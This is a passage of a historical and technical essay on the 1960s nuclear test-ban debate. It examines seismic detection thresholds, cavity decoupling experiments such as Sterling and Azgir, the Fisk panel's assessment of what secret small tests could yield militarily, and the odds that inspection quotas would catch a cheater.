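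The claim that tactical weapons mattered little had some support inside the government. Next to a passage in Seaborg's letter on the military value of better tactical warheads, Bundy wrote "not impressive". At the July 1962 meeting Rusk said secret tests could produce a new kind of bomb, but he thought it would add nothing to American strength at present, given the existing stockpile. (The minutes call the bomb "all-fission", probably a slip for "all-fusion", a weapon meant to kill mainly by radiation.) Wiesner said it would kill too slowly to be of much use on a battlefield.

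But Brown had been less dismissive before. In 1961 comments published by the Office of the Historian, he wrote that the importance of small pure-fusion weapons would depend partly on Soviet tactics. The United States "could be at a distinct disadvantage", politically as well as militarily, if the Soviets relied on these weapons and it had none. In *Memorandum from Brown to McNamara, March 20* (1962), he urged McNamara to oppose any ban that relied only on each country's own monitoring, because underground tests allowed real gains and a country could hide them if there were no inspections. Brown may have changed his mind by the time of the study, after the seismic results of mid-1962, or he may have thought that the gains were real but worth accepting in return for a ban with inspections.

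The study's point about escalation is also open to question. A side with inferior small weapons can compensate with larger ones only if it is willing to use them. In a war in Germany, an American commander might have been reluctant to answer a one-kiloton shell with a much larger weapon, since he would be destroying allied territory and risking a strategic exchange. If both sides wanted to keep the war small, the side with the better small weapons would have an advantage. The study's point is stronger if any use of nuclear weapons was likely to escalate anyway, but nobody could know that in advance.

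Finally, unlimited testing was not the only alternative to a comprehensive ban. The Chiefs had proposed to exempt small tests, and such a treaty would also have stopped the large Soviet tests. It would have secured *D* − *F* without the loss *L*, so if cheating is certain, the choice between the two treaties again depends on whether *G* is larger than *L*. Supporters of a comprehensive ban could reply that the Chiefs' treaty was probably not available, given the Soviet response to Eisenhower's threshold in 1960. By 1962 the neutral countries at Geneva were also pressing for a comprehensive ban. The limited treaty, which became available in July 1963, was harder to dismiss. By ending atmospheric tests, it hindered work on the large strategic weapons that the Foster–Brown study identified as most important to freeze, and it did not require the United States to tolerate any secret underground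 tests.

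## How large a secret underground test could be

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's estimates for granite, tuff and alluvium ran from about 1 to 22 kt, but in February 1963 they also said that a magnitude-4.0 network might miss "perhaps 50–100 KT decoupled". How much harm one-sided cheating could do depends heavily on which of these figures is realistic.

### From magnitude to yield

Seismologists convert magnitude into yield with a formula that they fit to past explosions of known size:

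*m* = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(*Y*)

Here *m* is the magnitude and *Y* is the yield in kilotons. The constant *a* is the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. Its value depends on the ground around the device and on the rock that the waves cross on their way to the instruments. The slope *b* is how much the magnitude rises when the yield grows tenfold. According to the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), a slope of 0.75 fits most past tests above a kiloton. With that slope, doubling the yield raises the magnitude by less than a quarter of a unit, and an error of 0.2 in the magnitude changes the estimated yield by a factor of nearly two.

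The Chiefs warned that an interim network with a threshold of magnitude 4.2 would miss tests several times as large as those a network with a threshold of 4.0 would miss. They seem to have overestimated the difference, which is less than a factor of two if the magnitude-yield slope is 0.75.

The constant *a* varies between test sites. The National Research Council gives 4.45 for the old Soviet site in eastern Kazakhstan, 4.30 for the Arctic site at Novaya Zemlya and 4.05 for Nevada, where the rock weakens the waves more. So magnitude 5.0 means roughly 5 kt in Kazakhstan but 18 kt in Nevada. At magnitude 4.0 the Nevada formula gives 0.9 kt, close to the Chiefs' figure for granite, while in Kazakhstan it corresponds to only a quarter to a third of a kiloton. If magnitudes from 1963 are comparable with modern ones, the network would have detected much smaller tests at the main Soviet site than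 the Chiefs believed.

According to *Seismic Source Size and Yield for Nuclear Explosions*, American officials had only a series of chemical explosions and a single underground nuclear one to calibrate the first formula. They needed it mainly to estimate how many earthquakes a year would be as large as an explosion of a given yield. An error in the constant *a* distorts that count as well. An analyst who applied the Nevada constant to Kazakhstan would place a Soviet test 0.4 of a magnitude too low. Because earthquakes become about ten times as common with each whole step down in magnitude, the analyst would then expect about two and a half times the true number of earthquakes at least as large as the test.

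The ground around the device matters most when it is dry and porous. Loose sand and gravel absorb much of the energy as the explosion crushes them, which is why the Chiefs' figure for alluvium was so high. Hard rock, salt and rock below the water table give magnitudes within about 0.1 of each other for the same yield, once seismologists correct for the path of the waves. Seismologists are still refining the formula relating magnitude to yield. Peacock (2026), in *Magnitude-yield relation for Soviet Peaceful Nuclear Explosions*, fitted a new version to Soviet civil explosions, excluding those in cavities because the ordinary formula does not apply to them.

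### Muffling the explosion

When a nuclear device explodes tightly packed in rock, much of its energy melts and deforms the rock, which produces strong seismic waves. In a large enough cavity, the hot gas expands before it reaches the wall, so the wall flexes and springs back instead of breaking. Most of the energy then stays in the cavity as compressed gas, and the seismic waves are much weaker. The *decoupling factor* is how many times stronger the waves from a tightly packed explosion are than those from the same explosion in a cavity. With a factor of 70, a 10-kt test in a cavity produces about the same signal as a tightly packed explosion of 150 tons. Once the cavity is large enough for the wall to spring back, enlarging it further does not increase the factor.

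This idea entered the test-ban debate in 1959 and made the monitoring problem look far worse. *Use of Large Cavities to Reduce Seismic Waves from Underground Explosions* calculated that a 1.7-kt explosion in a salt cavity would produce a seismic signal about 300 times smaller than the one measured from Rainier, an American test of the same yield in Nevada tuff. But that factor included both the effect of the cavity and the difference between salt and tuff.

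The first experiments used chemical explosives. In a series called Cowboy, scientists set off eight charges in cavities in a salt dome and nine tightly packed charges for comparison. *Seismic Decoupling for Explosions in Spherical Cavities* describes paired explosions in a Louisiana salt mine, where theory predicted that a cavity would reduce the seismic signal by a factor of about 100. The experiments confirmed that decoupling occurs, but the largest charge was only a few tons, hundreds of times smaller than a one-kiloton test.

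### The Fisk panel's estimates

In March 1961 Fisk's panel used the factor of 300 to estimate what a cheater could hide from the network then under negotiation. Its members included Harold Brown, Herbert York and J. Carson Mark, who had all worked in the weapons laboratories. Doyle Northrup came from the Air Force's monitoring office, Herbert Scoville from the CIA and General Alfred Starbird from the Atomic Energy Commission. The other members were Loper, General Austin Betts, Spurgeon Keeny, the physicists Hans Bethe, Richard Latter and Wolfgang Panofsky, and the seismologist Frank Press.

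Eight of the fourteen had already served on a working group under Bethe. Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, sent that group's report to the National Security Council (Killian 1958). The group expected a good network to detect and identify nuclear explosions in the Soviet Union and China, except for some small underground ones. This limitation was therefore known before anyone proposed decoupling.

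The panel estimated that the existing U.S. network outside Soviet territory could usually detect underground explosions larger than 5 to 10 kt in tuff. It could not identify any of them as explosions. The panel hoped to detect explosions of 1 to 2 kt by 1965. In early 1963 the Chiefs estimated the detection threshold at about 2 kt in tuff, so detection had improved faster than the panel expected.

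Of the 170 land stations in the proposed international network, 21 would have been in the Soviet Union. The panel put the cost of the ground systems, including ships and aircraft, at $1.8 billion to install and $400 million a year to run. It estimated their performance against underground tests in the Soviet Union at three dates after construction began:

| | After 2 years | After 4 years | After 6 years |
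|---|---|---|---|
| Unidentified events a year above magnitude 4.75 (20 kt in tuff) | 70–75 | 53–70 | 30–60 |
| Unidentified events a year above magnitude 4.35 (5 kt in tuff) | 190–195 | 170–190 | 130–180 |
| Detection limit in tuff, no cavity | 4–16 kt | 0.9–3.3 kt | 0.6–1.8 kt |
| Detection limit, decoupled by a factor of 300 | 1,200–4,800 kt | 270–1,000 kt | 180–560 kt |

The detection limit here is the smallest explosion that the network would have an even chance of locating at the worst-placed site. The panel warned that the number of unidentified events could be too high or too low by a factor of two or more. The number was probably too high if it was based on the Air Force's inflated count of small Soviet earthquakes.

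The positions of the stations mattered more than their exact number. If the Soviet Union had hosted 15 stations, as it proposed, instead of 21, the number of unidentified events would have risen by less than 10 percent. Concentrating the 21 stations in the regions with the most earthquakes would have cut the number of unidentified events above magnitude 4.75 from 30–60 a year to 14–18 after six years. The spacing rules that the Conference of Experts agreed in 1958 prevented this.

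Even a much denser network would have left some ambiguity. The panel considered automatic stations 200 kilometres apart, which might detect explosions of 10 tons. It assumed that analysts could not identify about 5 percent of the events, which left 60 unidentified events a year above the equivalent of 150 tons. These events would be smaller, but there would still be many more than inspectors could visit under any quota the two governments were discussing.

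The table's most alarming figures, those for decoupled explosions, imply that a finished network costing about $2 billion could miss a test of several hundred kilotons. But the panel had applied the factor of 300 "without regard to feasibility and cost" of building the cavity. It used a factor of about 75 when it examined in more detail a 50-kt test in a cavity somewhat too small for full decoupling. That test would look like one of about 0.7 kt, close to the finished network's limit. The panel thought that engineers could probably build a cavity for 90 kt, and was uncertain about anything larger.

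It estimated that a 50-kt test would cost about $7 million if the cavity could be used three times, three to five times as much as a test without a cavity. Digging the cavity and hiding the work would take two to five years. The estimates were preliminary and assumed American conditions, but the cost would hardly have stopped the Soviet Union, since one year's operating costs for the ground network would have paid for more than fifty such tests. The delay and the large excavation were more serious obstacles.

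A tester who stayed below the network's limit without a cavity would avoid most of this cost. The panel thought secrecy might double the price of a very small test but would cause little delay. It also expected a hidden underground test to allow about the same measurements as an open one. The panel's findings therefore support the Chiefs' concern about small tests better than they support the Chiefs' figure of 50 to 100 kt.

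### What the nuclear experiments measured

The first nuclear test of decoupling came after the 1963 treaty. In 1964 the United States exploded a 5.3-kt device called Salmon in a salt dome in Mississippi. Two years later it fired Sterling, a 0.38-kt device, in the cavity that Salmon had left. USGS's *Seismic measurements of explosions in the Tatum Salt Dome, Mississippi* (1967) describes the plan to compare the two signals with each other and with the signal from a chemical charge of about 2 tons. The National Research Council reports that the cavity reduced Sterling's signal by a factor of about 72, with an uncertainty of about 8. A calculation made just before the test had predicted a factor of 125.

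The Chiefs' estimate of 50 to 100 kt is 50 to 100 times their figure for granite, which happens to fit Sterling's factor. But Sterling was a very small explosion, and its result does not show that anyone could muffle a test a hundred times larger equally well.

The only nuclear evidence at a larger scale comes from Azgir, a salt dome in what is now Kazakhstan. In 1976 the Soviet Union exploded 8 to 10 kt in a cavity left by a 64-kt explosion five years earlier. The cavity was too small for full decoupling, and the measured decoupling factor was only 12 to 15, whereas computer models adjusted to match Sterling gave 50 to 65. Stations as far away as Canada recorded the explosion at magnitude 4.06, and news reports soon identified it as a decoupled nuclear test. The network the Chiefs were discussing in 1963 would probably have just barely detected it too.

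A larger cavity would have hidden the test better. The National Research Council calculates that a fully decoupled 10-kt explosion at Azgir would have had a magnitude of 3.4. By the same reasoning, a perfect cavity could have kept a test of about 40 kt below magnitude 4.0. A yield of 40 kt is close to the bottom of the Chiefs' range, but experts generally consider decoupling impractical above 10 kt. A realistic upper limit for 1963 is therefore about 10 kt with an excellent cavity and about 1 or 2 kt without one, except in loose ground.

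Even 10 kt may overstate what a cheater could hide. Sterling and Azgir both used cavities that larger nuclear explosions had made, and a cheater could not set off the first explosion without revealing the site. No country is known to have conducted a decoupled nuclear test in a mined salt cavity. A small American test in a mined cavity in Nevada in 1985 may have been decoupled, but by an unknown amount.

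Some specialists, including Turnbull and Leith, have argued that a country could dig cavities for tests well above a kiloton. But the council's seismologists judged tests of 1 to 10 kilotons with decoupling factors of 50 to 100 "not credible" for the countries that worry the United States, because the tester would have to hide the excavation, contain the radioactive gas and keep many people quiet. They thought a cautious cheater would not attempt more than about 500 tons in hard rock.

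Both views rest on surprisingly little evidence, given that opponents of a test ban had been citing decoupling for half a century. The United States never considered large experiments important enough to fund. The lack of data makes it harder to reassure a sceptical senator, but it also creates a serious problem for a cheater, who cannot rehearse at full size without risking exposure. If the explosion were more powerful than planned, or the cavity wall weaker, the cavity would muffle it much less than expected.

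### What monitors can detect now

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has not come into force, but its International Monitoring System already sends data to governments. The plan calls for 50 primary and 120 auxiliary seismic stations, and 151 other stations that record sound in the air and the sea or sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. By February 2011, about 83 percent of the whole system was in place.

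The National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002) concluded that the finished monitoring system would detect and identify explosions of at least 1 kt in every environment if nobody tried to hide them. Its panel included three former directors of American weapons laboratories, according to the Arms Control Association's *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban*. The panel thought underground explosions of 10 to 100 tons would be detectable, but that proving an explosion below a few kilotons was nuclear might require an on-site inspection.

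According to the 2012 study, stations outside a large country can monitor it because waves that travel through the deep earth weaken little between about 2,500 and 9,000 kilometres. Global monitoring with these waves can detect explosions as small as magnitude 3.8, or about 200 tons if the explosion is not in a cavity. Stations within 1,600 kilometres can detect magnitude 2.8, or about 20 tons, in places that monitors care about. Instruments at a test site could detect explosions as small as about 5 tons, but the host government would have to agree to them.

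Most of the improvement since 1963 has therefore come from nearby stations. The waves they record pass through the crust and upper mantle, where the rock varies greatly, so seismologists had to learn how each region distorts them. This work has also narrowed the gap between detecting an event and identifying it. Explosions produce strong compressional waves, while earthquakes produce more of the sideways waves that arrive later. By comparing the two at high frequencies, analysts can identify explosions of a few tons in some regions. This is harder in places such as the Middle East, where the sideways waves fade quickly. Looking for smaller explosions also means sorting through more events, with about 210 a day worldwide above magnitude 3.0 compared with about 21 above 4.0.

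Nearby stations make the biggest difference against decoupling. Multiplying the two thresholds by Sterling's factor of 70 gives about 14 kt for distant stations alone and 1.4 kt with regional ones. The factor also shrinks at high frequencies, which nearby stations record best. For a fully decoupled 10-kt explosion, the calculated factor falls from about 70 at low frequencies to about 15 at ten cycles per second. The first analysis of Sterling found this change at a much lower frequency than the simplest theory predicted, but *Sterling revisited* traced the discrepancy to a mistake in handling background noise and found near-perfect agreement with the theory.

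The National Academies also estimate that a tester in Asia, Europe, North Africa or North America who wanted at most a 10 percent chance of detection by the international system would have to stay below 1 kt, even with full decoupling. The thresholds above are for 90 percent detection, so a tester who stayed just below them would still run a large risk of being detected.

Apart from very small tests, the only other method of evasion that the National Research Council takes seriously is hiding an explosion among large mining blasts. Mining companies usually split a blast into many small charges and fire them in sequence, which makes its signal 30 to 100 times weaker than that of a single explosion, so a nuclear test of the same total energy would stand out. A tester would also have to contain radioactive gas, which may leak through cracks in the rock.

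The United States also has its own monitoring network, with classified sensors, satellites and intelligence, which it can concentrate on the countries it suspects. The National Research Council considers this network better than the international one, but secrecy limits how far the government can use the results in public, a problem Taylor had raised in July 1963. The international organization supplies data that every member can examine, but leaves each government to decide whether an event was a nuclear explosion.

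These thresholds apply to the networks of about 2007 to 2011, and stations added since should have lowered some of them. Decoupling remains the main uncertainty. On 30 September 2026 the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, set off chemical explosives in a tunnel in Nevada to improve its ability to detect decoupled explosions. According to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026), the agency also used radioactive tracers and will use the data to check its models and refine its detection methods. Earlier that year, the United States had accused China of conducting a decoupled test in 2020, which China denied.

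Better data should help, since models that matched the results from Sterling did not match those from Azgir. But a chemical explosive releases its energy from a much larger volume of material than a nuclear device does, and the 2012 study found that scientists were still unsure how to convert a chemical decoupling factor into a nuclear one.

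## What secret small tests could add to an arsenal

Kennedy also needed to know what Soviet weapons designers would gain from tests of a few kilotons if they could hide them. Fisk's panel, which had estimated in March 1961 what the monitoring network would miss, addressed this question in the last section of its report. General Loper would not accept that section.

### The panel's three cases

The panel considered three possible outcomes of the Geneva talks:

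- **Case I:** there is no treaty, and both countries test as much as they like.
- **Case II:** there is a total ban, and both countries keep it.
- **Case III:** there is a total ban, which the United States keeps and the Soviet Union evades as far as technology allows.

Under either ban, the laboratories could still run experiments that released no more nuclear energy than a ton of high explosive. Case III represented "the maximum possible risk rather than a certain development", with the Soviet Union testing up to 50 kt in muffling cavities underground and up to 200 kt in outer space. Muffling would add delay and expense, and the panel estimated that tests in space would cost three to ten times as much as open ones and take about twice as long. But it found it hard to quantify how much such obstacles, the need for secrecy and the political risk would restrain the Soviet Union.

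Most of the analysis compares Case III with Case I, which the panel regarded as the most conservative way to judge a treaty from a strictly military point of view. The Soviet Union tests in both cases, and more freely in Case I, so if the United States is worse off in Case III, this must be mostly because it has given up its own tests. Comparing Case III with Case II, where neither country tests, would measure the harm done by cheating itself. The panel described all three cases but did not assess that comparison separately. The loss *L* used earlier to analyze the Chiefs' rule also does not isolate this harm, because it compares one-sided small tests with small tests by both countries.

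The panel also expected a country that stopped testing to lose some confidence in the weapons it already had. Most American warheads were close variants of tested devices, not exact copies, and engineers would have to keep modifying them. The panel thought that after ten years or more, with experienced designers gone, "substantial doubts might arise" about whether the warheads would work properly. A country that tested secretly could avoid some of these doubts.

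### Missile silos and cities

Better warheads help some kinds of attack much more than others. A *counterforce* attack tries to destroy the enemy's missiles and bombers before the enemy can use them. A deterrent needs only enough weapons to survive such an attack, get past the enemy's defenses and strike back, mainly at cities.

For attacks on hardened targets such as missile silos, the panel calculated how much better accuracy, or how many more warheads, would have the same effect as a larger yield. Miss distance, the measure of accuracy here, is the radius within which half the warheads land.

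| Increase in yield | Equivalent reduction in miss distance | Equivalent increase in weapons reaching the target |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 20% | 1.6 times |
| 3 times | 30% | 2.0 times |
| 4 times | 40% | 2.5 times |
| 10–20 times | 50–60% | 5–7 times |

As a standard rule, the distance at which a blast destroys a hardened target grows with the cube root of the yield, so the area inside that distance grows with the yield to the power of two-thirds. Doubling the yield therefore makes that area about 1.6 times as large. Against silos whose positions the attacker knows, 100 warheads of the doubled yield would be about as effective as 160 of the old ones.

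This is a real gain, but the table also shows that an attacker could get the same result by cutting the miss distance by a fifth. The CIA's *DCI Briefing to Joint Chiefs of Staff* (1963), given on 30 July, also stated that accuracy mattered more than yield against hardened sites. A test ban doesn't limit guidance systems, so a Soviet government that wanted to threaten American silos could have worked on accuracy without violating the ban.

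The panel found that larger warheads would add little against cities, because existing ones would already destroy them so thoroughly. Retaliation depended on how many missiles survived. Lighter warheads could help indirectly by allowing smaller missiles that are easier to move, or by leaving room for decoys that confuse a defense. Mobility was worth more to the United States than to the Soviet Union, which already protected its missiles by keeping their locations secret.

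The panel therefore expected unlimited testing to make a first strike harder for both countries, because both would end up with lighter warheads and more mobile forces. If both countries kept a ban, it expected the United States to start with some advantage in warhead yield, although espionage would probably narrow it. Both could maintain a very strong deterrent. The most likely threats to that balance were better ways to hunt submarines, better air or missile defenses, or a means of locating most mobile missiles within 15 minutes, all of which depended mainly on technology other than nuclear explosives.

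If only the Soviet Union cheated, the American ability to strike first would be about the same as under unlimited testing. The Soviet ability would improve, but how much this mattered would depend on how much margin the American deterrent had. Suppose the United States needed 100 of its missiles to survive a Soviet attack. If it expected 500 to survive, better Soviet warheads that cut the number to 400 would make no difference. If it expected only 110 to survive, losing another 20 would leave it with only 90.

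The panel members disagreed about how likely such a narrow margin was. Loper argued that the yield of the surviving weapons mattered as well as their number, and that a much smaller force would be enough if each weapon had four times the yield. He was probably right about a force reduced to a handful of weapons, but his point matters less if hundreds survive. The CIA briefing gave some reason to think the margin was comfortable, at least in 1963. According to the briefing, US missiles had a distinct advantage in survivability because most deployed Soviet missile sites were not hardened.

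The panel's finding about strategic forces also depended on very ambitious cheating. If the Soviet Union could have hidden only underground tests of up to about 10 kt, and none in space, its gains would have been smaller than in Case III.

### Missile defense

The Chiefs' most alarming example in April 1963 was a Soviet missile defense that secret tests had made possible. The panel had identified several ways testing could help build one. Designers could make the interceptor's warhead lighter, cheaper or effective at a greater distance. They might use nuclear blasts to sort real warheads from decoys, though studies of this were not encouraging. They could also learn how high-altitude explosions interfere with radar and radio.

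The Soviet Union could have developed an interceptor warhead through secret underground tests, but studying radar interference would have required explosions at high altitude. The panel thought the Soviet Union could conceal some of these, at some risk, but probably not once a high-altitude monitoring system was in place. Better warheads would become very important only if the cost of finding targets, tracking them and processing the data fell drastically.

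By July 1963 the United States had conducted ten tests above 100,000 feet and the Soviet Union six, according to the CIA. The agency still thought neither country could be confident in a missile defense based on the results, and it expected both to overdesign their systems to allow for what they did not know. This supports part of the Chiefs' case, because further tests could have reduced the uncertainty. But small underground tests could not have supplied most of the missing information.

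### Battlefield weapons

The panel's findings on tactical weapons were much less reassuring. It defined these as weapons meant to fight, or deter, a war short of a strategic exchange. The panel thought that even if the Soviet Union tested at no more than one kiloton, it could achieve all the improvements then foreseen in tactical weapons of up to 20 to 50 kt. With only calculations and laboratory experiments, the United States could expect substantial progress in some areas but not the same range of weapons.

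This finding does not depend on large cavities or tests in space. Even after six years of construction, an unmuffled one-kiloton explosion would be close to the proposed network's detection limit. There was still plenty of room for invention in tactical weapons, and the panel expected the tester to find something useful and unforeseen, however small the tests.

The Soviet Union would be able to build tactical weapons with less fissile material, which could more than make up for any shortage. The panel described three situations in which the United States would then be at a disadvantage:

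- The two armies use nuclear weapons in many engagements, so both need large numbers of them.
- Opposing forces are so mixed together that only small weapons are usable.
- A commander needs to confine the effects to a small area and avoid damaging buildings and equipment.

The United States would have a large stock of fissile material by 1965–70, though, and could use it to build less efficient weapons. Soviet commanders would also have to consider that the Americans might respond with other nuclear weapons to which Soviet tactics were vulnerable, or that the war might spread. The Foster–Brown study, which panel member Harold Brown later helped direct, similarly argued that differences in the quality of tactical weapons mattered little.

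The panel members disagreed about how important these situations were and how far the United States could compensate by choosing different tactics. Loper objected that a large stock of material was no substitute for using it economically. Their disagreement was mostly about how a limited war would go, which better seismology could not have resolved. The answer also depended on American policy, which at the time was to place main but not sole reliance on nuclear weapons. A country that planned to fight with small nuclear weapons had more to lose from having inferior ones than a country that planned to avoid using them.

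### Could small tests lead to strategic weapons?

The consensus that tests below 3 kt were enough to study most weapon principles dated from July 1962. In February 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff applied it to tactical weapons, very cheap and relatively clean weapons, work on light strategic missiles such as the new American Minuteman, the protection of warheads against radiation, and possibly all-fusion weapons. Tests of up to 10 kt could let a country develop specific weapons for use on the battlefield, against aircraft and against submarines. The Chiefs thought such tests could also lead to a major advance in thermonuclear technology.

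If that is right, secret small tests could improve strategic weapons too, which weakens the Foster–Brown argument that a ban would freeze the weapons that mattered most. But producing a warhead that a government will rely on takes much more than studying a principle. The CIA expected Soviet designers to develop megaton warheads from underground tests of perhaps 200 kt, as the United States had done for Minuteman. A 200-kt test is more than sixty times the 3-kt limit.

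Seaborg had also emphasized large tests when he wanted Kennedy to resume testing in the atmosphere. In November 1961, according to the State Department, he wrote that for much of nuclear weapons technology, above-ground tests were "essential to any substantial future progress". He recommended at least 27 of them over about three months. Seaborg's letter and the July 1962 consensus are compatible if small tests can establish the principles but large ones are needed to turn those principles into finished weapons. In that case, a cheater limited to small tests could learn a lot about strategic weapons but would struggle to deploy new ones.

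The National Academy of Sciences reached a similar conclusion in 2002. A country with long experience could use tests of 1 to 2 kt to partly develop a component of a thermonuclear weapon. But the established nuclear powers already had fully tested components that did the same job. Replacing one of these with a partly tested component would add nothing to their capability and would make their weapons less reliable. In 1962, Haworth was concerned that secret work would leave the Soviets with a stock of designs ready for larger tests. That concern still applies, because a country that left the treaty could then carry out those tests.

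### What the Soviet tests of 1962 achieved

Soviet designers carried out many small tests in the open just before the Moscow treaty. According to the NSAM 205 Committee (1963), which reviewed Soviet testing for the American government, the United States detected 35 Soviet tests of fission weapons between August and December 1962, 26 of them with yields of 10 kt or less. In August 1963 the committee concluded that the Soviets now had better small warheads for tactical and defensive purposes, but that the advances "do not significantly alter their military capabilities".

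The committee also thought the Soviet Union undoubtedly had a small fission warhead suitable for missile defense if it needed one. That supports the panel's view that the warhead was not the hard part of missile defense.

This is probably the best evidence from the time on what a series of small tests was worth. A cheater would have needed much longer to conduct 26 such tests in secret. Some of the small explosions may have been larger designs that failed, so the count may overstate the effort that went into small weapons.

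But the 1962 tests took place while the United States was testing too. A long series by the Soviet Union alone might have had a larger effect on the balance. The committee admitted that tests of very small devices could have escaped detection. It also reported only ten days after the foreign ministers signed the treaty, when the administration needed the Senate's support, although the technical analysis behind its conclusion dated from June.

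### The National Academies' answer

The 2002 study assessed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 using nearly the same three cases as the Fisk panel: a world without the treaty, one in which every country kept it, and one in which some countries cheated within the limits of monitoring. Unlike the Fisk panel, it gave a direct answer on how the third case compared with each of the other two. It concluded that cheating would forfeit "very little of the benefit" of a treaty that everyone kept, and that the worst outcome with cheating was much better for the United States than the worst outcome without a treaty.

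The second answer depended mostly on countries other than the two main rivals. Without a treaty, many more of them might test and acquire advanced weapons. The Fisk panel had left these countries out of its three cases, but the 2002 study included the value of restraining them, the benefit called *G* earlier.

Ten years later the National Research Council updated the study's estimates of what tests of different sizes could achieve:

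| Yield | Chance of hiding the test | Country with little test experience | Country with long test experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (legal experiments) | No need to hide it | Simple, heavy fission weapons | Limited insight into more advanced weapons |
| Below 1 ton | Likely to stay hidden | Practice with weapons experiments | Safety checks, help with some problems in existing weapons |
| 1–100 tons | May stay hidden in some places | Safety checks, work on simple fission weapons | Weapons with yields well below 1 kt |
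| 100 tons–1 kt | Likely to be detected unless disguised | Improved fission weapons | Compact weapons of up to 1 kt |
| 1–10 kt | Unlikely to stay hidden | Start on advanced fission weapons, eventually small thermonuclear ones | Full development of some small thermonuclear weapons |
| Above 10 kt | Cannot be hidden | Eventually, a full range of thermonuclear weapons | New strategic weapons |

An experienced country could get new tactical weapons from tests it had some chance of hiding, but probably not new strategic ones. The council thought Russia and China would need several tests of more than a kiloton before they could deploy strategic weapons outside the range of their past designs. Monitors would probably detect those tests, even if the country tried to hide them.

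The countries best at hiding tests therefore had little to gain from them. Less experienced countries had more to learn, but would find it harder to build a cavity that did not leak and to keep the yield as low as intended. According to the 2002 study, one of them might, with difficulty, use hidden tests of 1 to 2 kt to make a somewhat lighter fission weapon. More of its missiles and aircraft could then carry the weapon, which would complicate American military operations in a regional war. This would be a real military gain, but repeated tests would carry a considerable risk of detection.

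The simplest weapons need no tests at all. Israel's case is one example. The United States had never tested the type of bomb it dropped on Hiroshima, and South Africa built six weapons without a nuclear test. For such weapons, the main obstacle is getting the fissile material.

The two studies also addressed the Fisk panel's concern about aging weapons. Secret Russian tests to keep its arsenal reliable would put the United States at a disadvantage only if it could not keep its own weapons reliable without testing, and the 2002 study judged that it could. In 2012, after nearly two decades without American tests, the council found that the established nuclear powers had all maintained their arsenals. The panel's doubts after "ten or more years" therefore proved manageable, at least for countries with large laboratories and plenty of old test data.

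These conclusions do not apply directly to 1963. By the time of the 2002 study, the United States had conducted more than 1,000 tests and the Soviet Union 715. Their designers had far less left to discover than in the early 1960s, so each small test was worth less. However, the Fisk panel thought that big surprises in the yield and weight of strategic warheads were already unlikely in 1961, which suggests that the difference is greatest for tactical weapons.

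The 2012 study also often considered whether a foreign advance would force the United States to resume testing, which is a narrower question than whether the advance would change the military balance. Russia, for example, could build new low-yield tactical weapons and use them to threaten American allies near its borders. The council saw no reason for the United States to test in response, and noted that Russia could almost certainly build such weapons from past designs without new tests. But an ally within range might still feel less secure, and the Fisk panel had been unable to agree on how much that kind of advantage mattered.

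### Why history did not settle the question

After 1963 the Soviet Union could legally test underground, at first at any size and later, under a treaty with the United States, up to 150 kt, so it did not need to rely on small secret tests. Like the Chiefs, the CIA expected unlimited underground testing to erase the American lead in small tactical weapons. It expected the same for light thermonuclear warheads, and it thought the two countries would eventually reach the same physical limits. Later Soviet progress therefore cannot show what Soviet designers would have achieved under a comprehensive ban with only hidden tests below a few kilotons.

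The moratorium of 1958 to 1961 came closest to a trial of what very small tests can add to an arsenal. The National Research Council reports that American laboratories conducted 46 very small nuclear experiments during it. Each could release no more nuclear energy than the energy in a pound of explosive, and Eisenhower did not count them as weapons tests. The laboratories used them to resolve safety problems in weapons already in production. They also considered using such experiments to develop new weapons, but the moratorium ended before anyone pursued this.

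Soviet scientists conducted about 90 similar experiments up to 1990 and seem to have made them a much more regular part of weapons development. The council still could not identify any significant advantage from testing below one ton. This finding doesn't settle the 1963 argument, because the Chiefs were worried about tests at least a thousand times larger.

Between the start of the testing pause in the 1990s and 2012, Russia and China introduced new missiles and submarines without any known nuclear tests, although the council could not rule out very small ones at their test sites. This shows that countries can improve their forces considerably while using warheads based on old designs. But Russia and China had developed those designs with decades of large tests. A comprehensive ban in 1963 would have stopped large Soviet tests much earlier in the country's weapons development. Small secret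 tests might have been worth more at that stage, but the Soviet Union could not have followed them with large ones to complete the work.

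## What chance of being caught would deter a cheater

Whether Soviet leaders would test secretly depended partly on how likely they thought they were to be caught. In February 1963 officials in Washington disagreed widely about the odds. ACDA claimed that a modest quota of on-site inspections would give "a good probability of detecting at least one of a series of tests" hidden among earthquakes. The Joint Chiefs of Staff answered that, by the Air Force's calculations, inspectors would probably not even visit the site of one. Both claims can be right, because the chance depends on the number of tests, earthquakes and inspections, and on how the inspectors choose where to go.

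### What a quota of inspections could catch

The Air Force expected roughly 150 unidentified Soviet events each year, of which 75 would show no sign of natural origin. Suppose the Soviet Union hides five tests among those 75 events, and inspectors visit seven of the resulting 80 at random. The chance that the first event they visit is not a test is 75/80. If it isn't, the chance for the second is 74/79, and so on down to 69/74 for the seventh. Multiplying the seven fractions gives 0.625, so the inspectors have about a 37.5 percent chance of visiting at least one test.

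The table keeps the five tests and varies the other assumptions.

| Natural events | Inspections | How often a visit to a test yields proof | Chance of proving at least one test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5 | Always | 28% |
| 75 | 7 | Always | 37.5% |
| 75 | 12 | Always | 57% |
| 75 | 20 | Always | 77% |
| 150 | 7 | Always | 21% |
| 75 | 7 | Half the time | 20% |
| 150 | 5 | A quarter of the time | 4% |

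The Chiefs had never approved fewer than 12 to 20 inspections, a number they derived from visiting a fifth of all suspicious events. At that rate, any one test has a one-in-five chance of being visited, however many earthquakes there are, and a series of five tests has about a two-in-three chance of at least one visit. A fixed quota gives less protection in a year with many earthquakes, and Fisk's panel had expected the number of earthquakes to vary by a factor of two from year to year. The Chiefs therefore had a reason to prefer a proportion, but they did not explain why it would take a fifth rather than a tenth to deter the Soviet Union.

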